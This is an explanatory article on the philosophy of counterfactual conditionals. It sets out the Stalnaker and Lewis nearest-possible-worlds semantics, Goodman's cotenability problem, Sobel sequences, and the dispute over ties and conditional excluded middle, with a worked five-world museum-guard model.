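# Counterfactuals and Nearest Possible Worlds: the Lewis–Stalnaker Semantics and Its Use in Causal and Temporal Reasoning

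## What is a counterfactual, and why do simpler kinds of "if" fail to capture it?

A counterfactual is a conditional sentence about how things would have been if something had been different, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The part after "if" is the antecedent (A), the rest is the consequent (C), and the whole sentence is commonly written A □→ C. Counterfactuals are also used outside logic to explain causation and properties such as fragility. On a natural view, Suzy's throw broke the window because the window would have stayed whole if she had not thrown. A glass is fragile if it would break on hitting the floor.

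It is harder to explain what makes a counterfactual true. The match was never struck, so nobody can observe the result of striking it. Most philosophers now start from the answer given by Robert Stalnaker in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis in a 1973 book. Roughly, A □→ C is true if C holds in the possible situations where A holds and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as they can. This is more elaborate than any conditional in an introductory logic course, and the case for it begins with the problems with those simpler conditionals.

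### Two kinds of "if" in English

Compare two sentences about the Kennedy assassination:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that somebody killed Kennedy should accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which philosophers call an indicative conditional. Hardly anyone should accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", unless they believe a backup gunman was waiting. Philosophers call this kind of sentence a subjunctive conditional or counterfactual.

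Lewis credited this pair to the philosopher Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own 1970 examples were about whether Kennedy would be alive today, and Adams claimed only that the subjunctive is justified and the indicative is not. He was careful not to infer that one is true and the other false, but that inference seems right for the pair above, given the facts as most people know them.

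Indicative conditionals and counterfactuals also differ when a speaker has just denied the antecedent. "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds wrong, while "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" is fine. But a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. A doctor may argue that Jones probably took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would show just the symptoms he shows now.

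### The material conditional

The "if" of elementary logic is the material conditional, A ⊃ C. It is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case, so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose nobody struck the match. Then "I struck the match ⊃ it lit" and "I struck the match ⊃ it turned into a frog" are both true. If we read counterfactuals as material conditionals, every one with a false antecedent is true.

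No truth table can capture the counterfactual "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples about the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970. "If she were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true, but "If she were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given her scorn for consumerism. Both sentences have a false antecedent and a false consequent. A truth table has only one entry for that combination, so it cannot make one sentence true and the other false.

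Stalnaker found the same fault in indicatives. A 1960s opinion survey might include the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the Vietnam war. A respondent who ticks "true" merely because they are sure China will stay out has reasoned badly. Stalnaker thought it would be too strong to fix this by requiring a connection between antecedent and consequent, which the truth table leaves out. A respondent who believes that domestic politics makes the use of nuclear weapons inevitable, whatever China does, should tick "true" even though they believe in no such connection.

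The respondent does believe that the weapons get used in every live possibility in which China enters the war.

### Possible worlds and the strict conditional

A possible world is a complete way things could be. Our own world is one, and another is just like it except for an extra pebble on a beach. We can treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, so the proposition that the match lit is the set of worlds in which it lit. An A-world is a world in which A is true. "A and C" is the set of worlds that are both A-worlds and C-worlds, "not A" is the set of worlds that are not A-worlds, and A entails C if every A-world is a C-world.

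Which worlds matter depends on the question. Physical possibility, for example, involves only worlds that obey our laws of nature. So logicians, following Saul Kripke's work of 1963, assign to each world w a set R(w) of worlds accessible from w. A is necessary at w (□A) if A is true in every world in R(w), and possible at w (◇A) if A is true in at least one.

The strict conditional □(A ⊃ C) is true at w if C holds at every A-world in R(w), that is, if R(w) contains no world where A holds and C fails. Charles Sanders Peirce stated the idea in 1896, and C. I. Lewis (no relation to David Lewis) built a logic around it in the 1910s.

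The strict conditional is a clear improvement because it separates the sensible sentence from the silly one. Let R(w) contain the worlds that share our laws and in which the match is dry and surrounded by air. In every one of these worlds where I strike the match, it lights and does not turn into a frog.

But whether a strict conditional is true depends on the choice of R(w), and any choice seems to give the wrong result for some counterfactuals. If R(w) is broad enough to include worlds where the room has no oxygen, "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is false. If R(w) is narrow, many antecedents are true at no world in it, and a strict conditional with such an antecedent is true whatever its consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this second problem with President Kennedy and universal healthcare. Even if he could not have passed it, it hardly follows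 that if he had, he would have extended coverage to insects. Lewis's theory also counts a counterfactual as true when its antecedent holds at no accessible world, so this example does not decide between the two theories. But the problem is more serious for the strict conditional, which needs a narrow R(w) to get ordinary counterfactuals right.

### Three inferences that fail

The better-known objection concerns logic. The strict conditional validates three patterns of inference, and all three follow from facts about sets.

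- **Strengthening the antecedent:** from "if A, C" infer "if A and B, C". Every world where A and B both hold is an A-world. If all accessible A-worlds are C-worlds, so are these.
- **Transitivity:** from "if A, B" and "if B, C" infer "if A, C". The accessible A-worlds lie inside the B-set, and the accessible B-worlds lie inside the C-set.
- **Contraposition:** from "if A, C" infer "if not C, not A". Each is true exactly when no accessible world has A without C.

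Each of these inference patterns has everyday counterexamples, though many instances seem harmless. For example, if the switch were up, the light would be on, so if the switch were up and painted red, the light would be on.

Against strengthening, Lewis used what philosophers now call Sobel sequences, after Howard Sobel. Adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one goes like this:

1. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race.
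2. If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost.
3. If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and my rivals were snails, I would have won.

The speaker can keep extending the list, and all of its sentences seem true together. If they are strict conditionals with one fixed R(w), sentence 1 means that I win in every accessible world where I am an Olympic athlete, including any where I have a broken leg. Sentence 2 means that I lose in all of those. Both can be true only if there are no accessible worlds where I am an Olympic athlete with a broken leg. Sentence 2 is then vacuously true, and so is "if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have won", which is not how anyone understands the sequence.

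Stalnaker's counterexample to transitivity concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist head of the FBI. If Hoover were a communist today, he would be a traitor. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist today. It does not follow that if Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a traitor. The first conditional is true because we hold fixed that he is an American, which we can't do when we suppose that he was born a Russian.

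Lewis's counterexample to contraposition involves a party that Olga attended. Boris wanted to go but stayed home to avoid her, and Olga would have been even keener to go if he had been there. So if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, because he would gladly have gone without her there.

These failures are linked. Stalnaker pointed out that transitivity implies strengthening, because "if A and B, A" is trivially true and chaining it to "if A, C" yields "if A and B, C". Contraposition also implies strengthening, provided that a conditional stays true when its consequent is weakened. Contraposing "if A, C" gives "if not C, not A". Since "not A" implies "not both A and B", weakening the consequent gives "if not C, not both A and B", and contraposing again gives "if A and B, C". Anyone who accepts that the conditionals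 in a Sobel sequence are all true must therefore give up strengthening, transitivity and contraposition, whether or not they accept the Hoover and Boris counterexamples.

### Goodman's problem

Nelson Goodman described the difficulty behind these examples in 1947. Striking a match does not logically guarantee that it lights. Lighting also requires oxygen, a dry head, not too much wind, enough friction and the actual laws of chemistry. Someone who says "If the match had been struck, it would have lit" assumes all of this without mentioning it. Goodman asked which facts a speaker may keep alongside the antecedent.

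When we suppose that the match was struck, we can't hold all the actual facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. Keeping only the facts that are logically consistent with the antecedent doesn't help, since a struck match can stay unlit without contradiction. Goodman called the facts we may keep "cotenable" with the antecedent. The obvious definition is that a fact is cotenable with A if it would still be true if A were true, but this definition is itself a counterfactual, so the analysis is circular.

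Careful wording alone does not remove the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is determined to prevent a fire and would strike the match only if it were wet. The match is in fact dry. Dryness, oxygen, a strike and the laws of nature together imply a flame, but it seems false that the match would have lit if this person had struck it. We therefore have to leave the match's dryness out of the premises, and the only evident reason is that the match would have been wet if struck.

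The nearest-worlds approach does not require a list of the facts to hold fixed. Stalnaker's first approximation was to consider a world where A holds and which otherwise "differs minimally from the actual world". The facts that stay the same are those that hold in that world. The approach also explains why strengthening the antecedent can fail. In the nearest worlds where I am an Olympic athlete, my legs are sound. The worlds where I am an Olympic athlete with a broken leg are further away, and the race may go differently there. Each counterfactual is still strict over a range of worlds, but the range varies with the antecedent, so Lewis called his conditional "variably strict".

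It is unclear how far this solves Goodman's problem, because the phrase "differs minimally" does not settle why a world where the struck match lights should be nearer than one where the oxygen fails at the crucial moment and the match stays unlit, as it actually did. Stalnaker acknowledged this and distinguished the logical problem of conditionals, which the theory is meant to solve, from the "pragmatic problem" of choosing among the acceptable ways to rank worlds. Context clearly affects the choice. W. V. Quine's example was Caesar in command in Korea. When discussing his ruthlessness, we want to say he would have used the atom bomb, but when discussing his weapons, we want to say he would have used catapults.

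### A strict conditional with a moving domain

If context matters this much, the strict conditional may not have been refuted. Ken Warmbrōd argued in 1981 that R(w) reflects what the participants in a conversation take for granted, and that it changes as they talk. A strict conditional whose antecedent holds nowhere in R(w) is useless to them, so they charitably enlarge R(w) until the antecedent holds somewhere. On this view a Sobel sequence is no counterexample to strengthening, because the speaker changes the domain between one sentence and the next, and a counterexample would need a true premise and a false conclusion under the same domain.

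This idea gained new support when the linguist Irene Heim noticed that Sobel sequences sound much worse in reverse. Without that evidence, it could look like a trick for explaining away awkward data. Someone might say, "If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost," and then, "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won." The natural reply is "Not if you had a broken leg." *Reversible Sobel Sequences*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives a political example. One can accept that war would have followed if the US had scrapped its nuclear arsenal in 1965, and then that peace would have followed if every country had scrapped its own. In the reverse order, the claim about the US seems doubtful at best.

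On Lewis's theory both sentences of such a pair are true in either order, so the theory alone does not explain the difference. Kai von Fintel (2001) and Anthony Gillies (2007) explain it with theories in which a counterfactual enlarges the domain of worlds if necessary, and the domain stays enlarged afterwards. In the normal order, the plain sentence about the athlete is true because the domain does not yet include worlds where the athlete has a broken leg. The broken-leg sentence then adds them. In the reverse order, those worlds are already in the domain when the plain sentence is evaluated, and the athlete loses in some of them, so the plain sentence is false.

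Von Fintel also appealed to words like "any" and "ever", which are acceptable in "I doubt Ann ever saw any movies" but not in "I believe Ann ever saw any movies". A popular hypothesis in linguistics is that these words need a setting in which a claim carries over from the general to the specific: if I doubt that Ann is at the movies, I doubt that she is at the movies eating popcorn. "If Ann had ever seen any movies" is grammatical, which suggests that strengthening the antecedent is valid after all. This is weaker evidence than the reversed sequences because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such words are also allowed with "exactly", in questions and with superlatives, where claims don't carry over in this way.

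Some reversed sequences sound fine. Krassnig (2022) discusses a speaker who holds up a dry match, with no water about, and says that if they had struck it and it had been soaked, it would not have lit, but that if they had struck it, it would have lit. This is a serious problem for a theory on which the reverse order always fails. Sarah Moss had proposed in 2012 that the bad cases sound wrong because the speaker raises a possibility, such as a broken leg, and then asserts something that ignores it without being in a position to rule it out. The person with the dry match can rule out the soaking, so their remark is acceptable. Sennet and Fisher (2026) defend Lewis's semantics with a supplement of this kind. They offer counterexamples to von Fintel on both reversed sequences and "any", and argue that the combined view does at least as well on the data and sometimes better.

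That position seems stronger at present, though other linguistic evidence may yet favour a strict conditional. Even then, nearness would be hard to avoid. If the domain expands to include worlds where the athlete has a broken leg, it must exclude those where the athlete is racing snails, or "I would have lost" comes out false. Warmbrōd and von Fintel both admit only the antecedent-worlds most similar to the actual one. Gillies uses no similarity ranking but still has to say which facts stay fixed when the domain expands, which is Goodman's question again.

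## How do Stalnaker and Lewis pick out the nearest possible worlds?

Before turning to possible worlds, Stalnaker asked how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. He took his answer, now called the Ramsey test, from a remark the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made in 1929.

### From belief to truth

Ramsey's remark covers a respondent who has no opinion about whether China will enter the Vietnam war. To judge the survey statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters, they should add "China enters the war" to their beliefs, as a supposition, and see whether they then believe that the United States uses nuclear weapons. Stalnaker extended this to respondents who do have an opinion. One who already believes that China will enter has nothing to add, so they should think of the conditional exactly what they think of its consequent. One who believes that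 China will stay out also has to give up whatever beliefs conflict with the antecedent, because just adding it would produce a contradiction.

The test explains why a connection between antecedent and consequent matters only sometimes. Someone who thinks that Chinese entry would provoke a nuclear response adds the consequent to their beliefs when they add the antecedent. Someone who expects the weapons to be used anyway already believes the consequent and has no reason to drop it.

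However, this is a test for belief, and its result varies with the believer. Stalnaker wanted truth conditions that did not depend on anyone's opinions, so he replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world. Just as the test has believers change their beliefs only as far as consistency requires, this world differs from ours only as much as the antecedent requires.

The truth of a counterfactual can depend on facts that the speaker does not know. Stalnaker imagined wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The relevant world has the same history as ours up to yesterday and the same boss, including habits and moods that Stalnaker does not know about. He can therefore look for evidence about that world in this one, for example by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in.

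Dohrn, in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, argues that truth conditions for counterfactuals don't follow from the Ramsey test. The test works only on what a person believes, but facts they don't know are crucial to which world is nearest. So even if the test required the smallest possible change in beliefs, it would not follow that a counterfactual concerns the world with the smallest change in facts. The Kennedy sentences show why this matters. Someone who knows that Kennedy was murdered, and then supposes that Oswald didn't do it, will still believe that somebody did. They will conclude that someone else killed Kennedy, which is the right verdict on the indicative but the wrong one on the counterfactual. Dohrn suspects that the trouble comes from Stalnaker's failure in 1968 to separate the two kinds of conditional. Stalnaker offered the test only as a "heuristic aid", and for counterfactuals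 that is probably the most it can be. The case for his truth conditions must rest on how well they handle inferences and examples.

### Stalnaker's selection function

Stalnaker's selection function f takes a proposition A and a world w and returns the nearest world to w where A is true. The counterfactual A □→ C is true at w exactly when C is true at the world f returns. If A is impossible, it is true at no possible world, so f returns an "absurd world" where every sentence is true, including contradictions.

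*Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic* (Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss 2026) uses an equivalent version that omits the absurd world. Here f(A, w) is a set of accessible worlds that contains the nearest A-world if there is one and is empty otherwise. A □→ C is true at w if every world in f(A, w) is a C-world, which holds trivially when the set is empty.

Not every function of this type will do. Stalnaker required the following, stated here for sets:

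| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A holds at any world that f returns for A. | f(A, w) ⊆ A |
| Centering | If A is already true at w, f returns w itself. | If w ∈ A, then f(A, w) = {w} |
| A value whenever A is possible | f returns nothing only if A holds at no accessible world. | If f(A, w) = ∅, then A ∩ R(w) = ∅ |
| Uniformity | If B holds at the nearest A-world and A holds at the nearest B-world, they are the same world. | If f(A, w) ⊆ B and f(B, w) ⊆ A, then f(A, w) = f(B, w) |
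| Uniqueness | f never returns more than one world. | f(A, w) has at most one member |

Success guarantees that sentences like "if snow is white, then snow is white" are true. If f could return no world for a possible antecedent A, then "if A, then B and not B" would be true, so a consistent supposition would lead to a contradiction. Centering reflects the idea that no other world resembles a world as closely as it resembles itself. Stalnaker did not list uniqueness as a separate condition in his paper, because his function returned a single world by definition. Lewis rejected uniqueness.

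Uniformity is less obvious. Suppose that Bob comes to the party in u, the nearest world where Ann comes, and that Ann comes in v, the nearest world where Bob comes. Then Ann and Bob both come in u and in v. If u and v were different, f would have to rank u above v to select u from the worlds where Ann comes, and v above u to select v from the worlds where Bob comes. No single ranking can do both, so u and v have to be the same world.

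### Getting a ranking out of the choices

These conditions ensure that f's choices always agree with one fixed ranking of the accessible worlds, and we can recover that ranking from the choices. To find out which of two accessible worlds u and v is nearer to w, we apply f to the proposition {u, v}, which is true only at those two worlds. The world that f returns is the nearer one.

These pairwise results never form a cycle in which u beats v, v beats x and x beats u. Take any three accessible worlds u, v and x, and suppose that f returns u for {u, v, x}. The world f returns for {u, v} lies in {u, v, x}, and u lies in {u, v}, so by uniformity f returns u for {u, v} as well. The same reasoning applies to {u, x}, so u beats both v and x, which rules out a cycle. The same argument with a proposition A in place of {u, v, x} shows that the world f returns for A beats every other accessible A-world,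 so f returns the highest-ranked A-world.

We can also go from a ranking to a selection function. If w is ranked first, there are no ties, and every possible antecedent has a highest-ranked world where it is true, then the function f that returns that world meets all five conditions.

To recover the ranking, f has to take propositions, not sentences, as input, because English may have no sentence that is true at exactly u and v. Stalnaker used propositions for another reason. As Kocurek and colleagues point out, he wanted a theory of belief and action that would cover creatures without language, so its basic objects could not be sentences.

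### Lewis's spheres

Stalnaker described possible worlds as situations that a thinker can pick out by stipulation, although many truths about them remain to be discovered. Lewis, in a 1973 paper reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, held that other worlds "do not differ in kind from ours". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* calls this position concrete modal realism and associates it with his later book *On the Plurality of Worlds*. The semantics works on either view.

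Lewis explained that we need a notion of nearness because there is no world where the antecedent holds and everything else is as it actually is. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions or the psychological laws behind his decision would have been different, and so would the orders in his camp and the sound of the oars. "Differences never come singly," Lewis wrote, so we have to settle for a world without gratuitous differences.

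The antecedent determines how large a difference from the actual world counts as gratuitous. Worlds with a different law of gravity are irrelevant to "if I had just let go of my pen", but we need to include them when evaluating "if the planets travelled in spirals".

Lewis represented nearness with spheres. A sphere around a world w is a set of accessible worlds, each of which is nearer to w than any world outside the set. Of any two spheres around w, one contains the other. Otherwise, there would be a world u in only the first and a world v in only the second, and each would be nearer to w than the other. Spheres represent degrees of similarity without numerical measurements.

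We can say the same thing with an ordering. Write u ≤ v for "u is at least as near to w as v is", and u < v for "u is nearer to w than v is". Lewis's ordering is what mathematicians call a total preorder on the accessible worlds:

- Every world is at least as near as itself (u ≤ u).
- If u ≤ v and v ≤ x, then u ≤ x.
- For any two worlds u and v, either u ≤ v or v ≤ u.

Two worlds u and v tie if u ≤ v and v ≤ u. A sphere is any set of accessible worlds that contains, for each of its members, every world at least as near as that member. We can also define the ordering from the spheres, so that u ≤ v if every sphere that contains v also contains u.

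Each world needs its own ordering of worlds. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, illustrated this with the claim that he would find a penny if he checked his pocket. If there is a penny in it, worlds where he checks and finds none differ from ours more than they need to, so the claim is true. If there is no penny, worlds where he checks and finds one differ needlessly, so the claim is false. The formal theory doesn't specify what makes one difference count for more than another.

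### The truth clause

For Lewis, A □→ C is true at w if and only if one of these conditions holds:

1. No accessible world is an A-world.
2. There is an accessible A-world u such that every accessible A-world v with v ≤ u is a C-world.

Here u marks a cut-off, and C must hold at every A-world at least as near as u. In terms of spheres, this means that some sphere contains an A-world and "A ⊃ C" is true at every world in that sphere. The conditional is variably strict because the cut-off can be further out when the antecedent is more far-fetched.

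It is enough that *some* cut-off works, because moving the cut-off closer to w never makes a true counterfactual false. If all the A-worlds up to u are C-worlds, so are all the A-worlds up to any nearer one. For the same reason, two cut-offs can't give conflicting results. Suppose that u made A □→ C true and v made A □→ not-C true, with u at least as near to w as v. Then u is an A-world within both cut-offs, so C would be both true and false at u, which is impossible. The same argument applies if v is at least as near as u.

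The non-vacuous part of Lewis's clause requires a world u where A and C are both true, and no world as near as u where A is true and C is false. The first condition alone can't be enough, because there are possible worlds, perhaps very remote ones, in which a struck match turns into a frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the non-vacuous part as the condition that some accessible world where A and C hold is nearer than any accessible world where A holds and C fails.

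Lewis wanted to allow for antecedents with an endless series of ever nearer A-worlds and no nearest ones. If a counterfactual required only that C hold at all the nearest A-worlds, it would then be true for any C, because there would be no nearest A-worlds to check. Under Lewis's clause, C still has to hold at all A-worlds from some point inwards. When there are nearest A-worlds, the two conditions give the same result, since we can choose one of those worlds as u.

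The first condition makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true, whatever its consequent. Stalnaker got the same result from his absurd world. Not everyone accepts this result, but it lets us define necessity from the counterfactual, since "A is necessary" is equivalent to "if A were false, A would be true". If A is necessary, A is false at no accessible world, so this counterfactual is vacuously true. If A is not necessary, A is false at some accessible world, and A can't be true at any such world, so the counterfactual is false.

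"Impossible" here means true at no accessible world. Lewis followed Stalnaker in allowing that some worlds may be so remote that they should always be ignored, but he could think of "no very convincing cases" of such worlds. Anyone who dislikes the restriction can count every world as accessible.

### True antecedents

Under centering, each world w is nearer to itself than any other world is. In Lewis's system of spheres, {w} is therefore the smallest nonempty sphere around w. A counterfactual whose antecedent is true at w thus has the same truth value there as its consequent.

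Suppose someone who doesn't know that Jo caught the early train says, "If Jo had caught the early train, she would have been on time." If Jo was late, we can reply, "Wrong. She did catch it, and she was late." If she was on time, we can reply, "Right. She did catch it, and she was on time." Both replies rely on centering, but Lewis found the first kind of reply more compelling. If Jo was on time only by a fluke, that seems a poor reason to agree that she would have been on time.

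Lewis showed how to keep the reply "Wrong" while giving up the reply "Right". Other worlds may be as near to w as w itself, but none may be nearer. If Jo is late in one of these equally near worlds, the counterfactual is false even if she was actually on time, so "Right" is no longer guaranteed to be correct. If she was actually late, the counterfactual is false because w is among the nearest worlds, so "Wrong" is still correct.

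The philosopher Lee Bowie gave a different argument against centering. Bowie argued that some respects of similarity are irrelevant, so a world that differed from ours only in those respects should be exactly as near to ours as ours is to itself. Lewis answered that there may be no such worlds, because a difference in an irrelevant respect may require a difference in a relevant one. For example, the ratio of vowels to consonants is irrelevant when we compare two philosophers' writings, but writings that matched in every relevant respect would match word for word, so the ratio would match too. This answer shows only that centering could be correct despite the objection. Lewis kept the condition, though in 1981 he said only that he was "on the whole persuaded" of it.

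### Might

To deny that a glass would have broken if you had dropped it, it is natural to say that it might not have broken. Lewis took this as the basis for a definition. A ◇→ C, read "if A were so, C might be so", is the denial of A □→ not-C:

A ◇→ C = not (A □→ not-C)

The truth condition for the "might" counterfactual A ◇→ C follows from the clause for □→. A ◇→ C is true at w if there is an accessible A-world and, for every accessible A-world u, there is an A-world at least as near as u where C holds. When there are nearest A-worlds, this means that C holds at one or more of them, whereas the "would" counterfactual A □→ C requires C to hold at all of them.

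Stalnaker can't accept this definition. If there is always only one nearest A-world, whatever is true at some nearest A-world is true at all of them, and "the glass might have broken" would mean that it would have broken. Lewis thought that Stalnaker would not easily find another account of "might". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker later proposed treating the sentence as an ordinary would-counterfactual with "might" applied to the whole of it, roughly "it might be that the glass would have broken if you had dropped it".

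### A model with five worlds

Suppose a museum has two night guards. Otto stands at the only door to the gallery, and Ida patrols inside. A thief is waiting for a chance to take a painting. There are three atomic sentences: I ("Ida leaves her post"), O ("Otto leaves his post") and T ("the thief succeeds"). In the actual world w, both guards stay and the thief fails. The table lists all the accessible worlds in order of nearness to w.

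| World | I | O | T | Place in the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | false | false | nearest |
| w1 | true | false | false | second |
| w2 | false | true | false | tied for third |
| w3 | false | true | true | tied for third |
| w4 | true | true | true | furthest |

In symbols, w < w1 < w2, w2 ties with w3, and w3 < w4. World w1 comes straight after w because Ida nearly slipped out that night. Worlds w2 and w3 tie because, if Otto alone had left, it would have been a matter of luck whether the thief ran into Ida. The spheres around w are {w}, {w, w1}, {w, w1, w2, w3} and the set of all five worlds. The empty set also fits the definition but makes no difference. This ordering is for counterfactuals evaluated at w, and those evaluated at w1 need another ordering, centred on w1.

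Here is a Sobel pair, modelled on an example of Lewis's about people who shirk their duty:

- If Ida had left, the thief would have failed.
- If Ida and Otto had both left, the thief would have succeeded.

The antecedent of "if Ida had left, the thief would have failed" is I, which is true at w1 and w4. If we use w1 as the cut-off, the only I-world at least as near as w1 is w1 itself. The thief fails there, so the sentence is true. For the sentence about both guards, the antecedent "I and O" is true only at w4, where the thief succeeds, so this sentence is also true, and non-vacuously so because w4 is accessible. A strict conditional covering all five worlds would make the sentence about Ida alone false, because Ida leaves at w4 and the thief succeeds there.

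Now suppose that Otto had left. The O-worlds are w2, w3 and w4. Any cut-off we choose lets in both w2, where the thief fails, and w3, where the thief succeeds. So "If Otto had left, the thief would have succeeded" and "If Otto had left, the thief would have failed" are both false. The might-counterfactuals "If Otto had left, the thief might have succeeded" and "If Otto had left, the thief might have failed" are therefore both true. Stalnaker would have to rank one of w2 and w3 above the other, which would make one of the two would-counterfactuals true.

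This ordering gives us a selection function f, where f(A, w) is the set of accessible A-worlds for which no other accessible A-world is nearer to w. Then f(I, w) = {w1}, f(O, w) = {w2, w3} and f(I and O, w) = {w4}. For T the function returns {w3}, so if the thief had succeeded, Ida would have been on patrol. For not-T it returns {w}, because the thief actually failed.

We can recover the ordering by looking at pairs again: u ≤ v if u is in f({u, v}, w). The function f returns both worlds for {w2, w3}, so they tie. It returns only w1 for {w1, w4}, so w1 is nearer than w4. Once ties are allowed, uniformity no longer guarantees a ranking, so we need a stronger condition. If A entails B, and some of the worlds that f returns for B are A-worlds, then f must return exactly those A-worlds for A. In the model, f returns w2 and w3 for O. It returns only w3 for the narrower antecedent "Otto leaves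 and the thief succeeds", as the condition requires.

The thief does not succeed while Otto is at his post in any of the five worlds. "If the thief had succeeded while Otto was at his post, Ida would have left" is therefore vacuously true, and so is the same counterfactual with "stayed" in place of "left". The matching might-counterfactuals are both false, since each is the negation of one of these. So, given this antecedent, it is true in the model that Ida would have left but false that she might have.

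## Is there always exactly one nearest world?

Stalnaker's selection function returns a single world for every possible antecedent. Lewis thought this was too strong a requirement, because several worlds can tie for nearest and because there can be an endless series of nearer worlds with none nearest. Impossible antecedents raise a separate problem because they are true at no possible world.

### Ties

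Georges Bizet was a French composer and Giuseppe Verdi an Italian one. Suppose, as in an example of Quine's, that they had been compatriots. Presumably both would have been French or both would have been Italian, since dual citizenship would be an unnecessary further difference from the actual world. If Verdi had once come close to settling in France, the world where both are French might be nearer. But Lewis saw no reason to expect one world to be nearer in every case.

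If the theory requires exactly one nearest world but two are equally near, it has no world to check. Treating the antecedent as impossible would make every consequent follow, so it would be true that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been Ukrainian. Lewis avoids this by checking all the nearest worlds.

Stalnaker assumes that there is only one nearest A-world, an assumption known as uniqueness. If u is that world, any sentence C is either true at u, which makes A □→ C true, or false at u, which makes A □→ not-C true. So at least one of the two counterfactuals is always true (both are if A is impossible). This principle, called conditional excluded middle, is the main difference between the axiom systems for Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories. Lewis has to reject it because he allows ties, and if a C-world ties with a not-C-world for nearest A-world, both counterfactuals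 are false.

Stalnaker defended the principle in 1981 by treating apparent ties as indeterminacy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* explains, he compared them to borderline colours. We may be tempted to deny both that a patch is red and that it is not red, even though "it is red or it is not red" seems true. Similarly, our usage may not settle which selection function we are using. Stalnaker borrowed Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on every way of settling the matter, false if it is false on every way, and neither otherwise.

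The two theories give these verdicts on Bizet and Verdi:

| Sentence | Lewis | Stalnaker (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| If they had been compatriots, both would have been French. | false | neither |
| If they had been compatriots, both would have been Italian. | false | neither |
| If they had been compatriots, both would have been French or both Italian. | true | true |
| Either both would have been French if they had been compatriots, or it is not so that both would have been French in that case, with "not" applied to the consequent alone. | false | true |

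The last sentence is an instance of conditional excluded middle. Every way of breaking the tie makes one of its disjuncts true, but which one varies.

The theories agree about which simple counterfactuals are true. Each tied world is the nearest one under some way of breaking the tie, so the consequent C holds however we break the tie exactly when it holds at all the tied worlds. The theories disagree about which simple counterfactuals are false, and about compound sentences.

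Lewis could not object to indeterminacy as such, because he relied on it himself. John Pollock had argued that some pairs of worlds are incomparable, with neither nearer than the other and no tie between them. Lewis replied that there are instead several complete rankings, and we have never decided which is the right one. Stalnaker extends this treatment to ties.

But not every tie looks like vagueness. Dohrn points out that a speaker can resolve the Bizet case by adding detail. If we imagine that Bizet's ancestors had moved to Italy, it becomes natural to say that Bizet would have been Italian. With a fair coin that nobody tossed, however, "heads" and "tails" are already precise possibilities, and any choice between them seems arbitrary.

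### "Might" and "not"

Stalnaker could not accept Lewis's definition, on which "might" denies "would not". He instead applied "might" to the whole conditional, to say what is possible for all we know. The two accounts differ on Lewis's penny example. Suppose my pocket is empty but I don't know it, and I say, "If I had looked in my pocket, I might have found a penny." This is false on Lewis's account and true on Stalnaker's. English seems to allow both uses. But Stalnaker's reading fits the coin example poorly, because someone who knew all the physical facts would still say that the coin might have landed heads.

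Neither account handles every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of saying that if John had turned up at a party, he would have had a drink and might have enjoyed it. If "might" applies to the whole sentence, the speaker is no longer saying that John would definitely have had a drink. Lewis uses separate connectives for "would" and "might", but here a single "if" governs both.

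The evidence from negation favours Stalnaker. If conditional excluded middle holds, then denying A □→ C amounts to asserting A □→ not-C, at least when A is possible. English seems to work this way. To deny that Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots, we naturally say that he would not have been, which on Lewis's theory is a different claim from the denial. Lewis conceded that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been, and then add that he either would or would not have been. But he pointed out that we can deny a whole counterfactual by saying that Bizet might not have been Italian.

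Sentences about "no" and "every" are harder for Lewis. Robert Williams (2010) compared these two, on the assumption that every student either passes or fails:

- No student would have passed if they had goofed off.
- Every student would have failed if they had goofed off.

The sentence with "no" and the sentence with "every" seem to mean the same thing. The first says of each student that it is not the case that they would have passed. The second says of each student that they would not have passed. Conditional excluded middle lets us infer the second claim from the first. Without that principle, if each student's result would have been a matter of luck, the "no" sentence is true and the "every" sentence is false.

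*Illusions of Commutativity* (Todd, Rabern and Schwarz) argues that this evidence proves less than it appears to. "No one who is here should leave" seems equivalent to "Everyone who is here should stay". By the same reasoning, for any act, either you should do it or you should refrain from it, so nothing would be optional. Similarly, "No student thinks they passed" seems equivalent to "Every student thinks they failed", but it doesn't follow that everyone has an opinion about everything, since a typical two-year-old has no view on whether Homer was a real person.

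We can also cancel the apparent equivalence. "It's not the case that you should eat pizza, and it's not the case that you shouldn't" is coherent, if a little stilted. Todd and colleagues find the same with counterfactuals. Many philosophers have said it is not true that an untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed, and not true that it would have landed tails. If conditional excluded middle were a law of logic, such remarks should sound contradictory.

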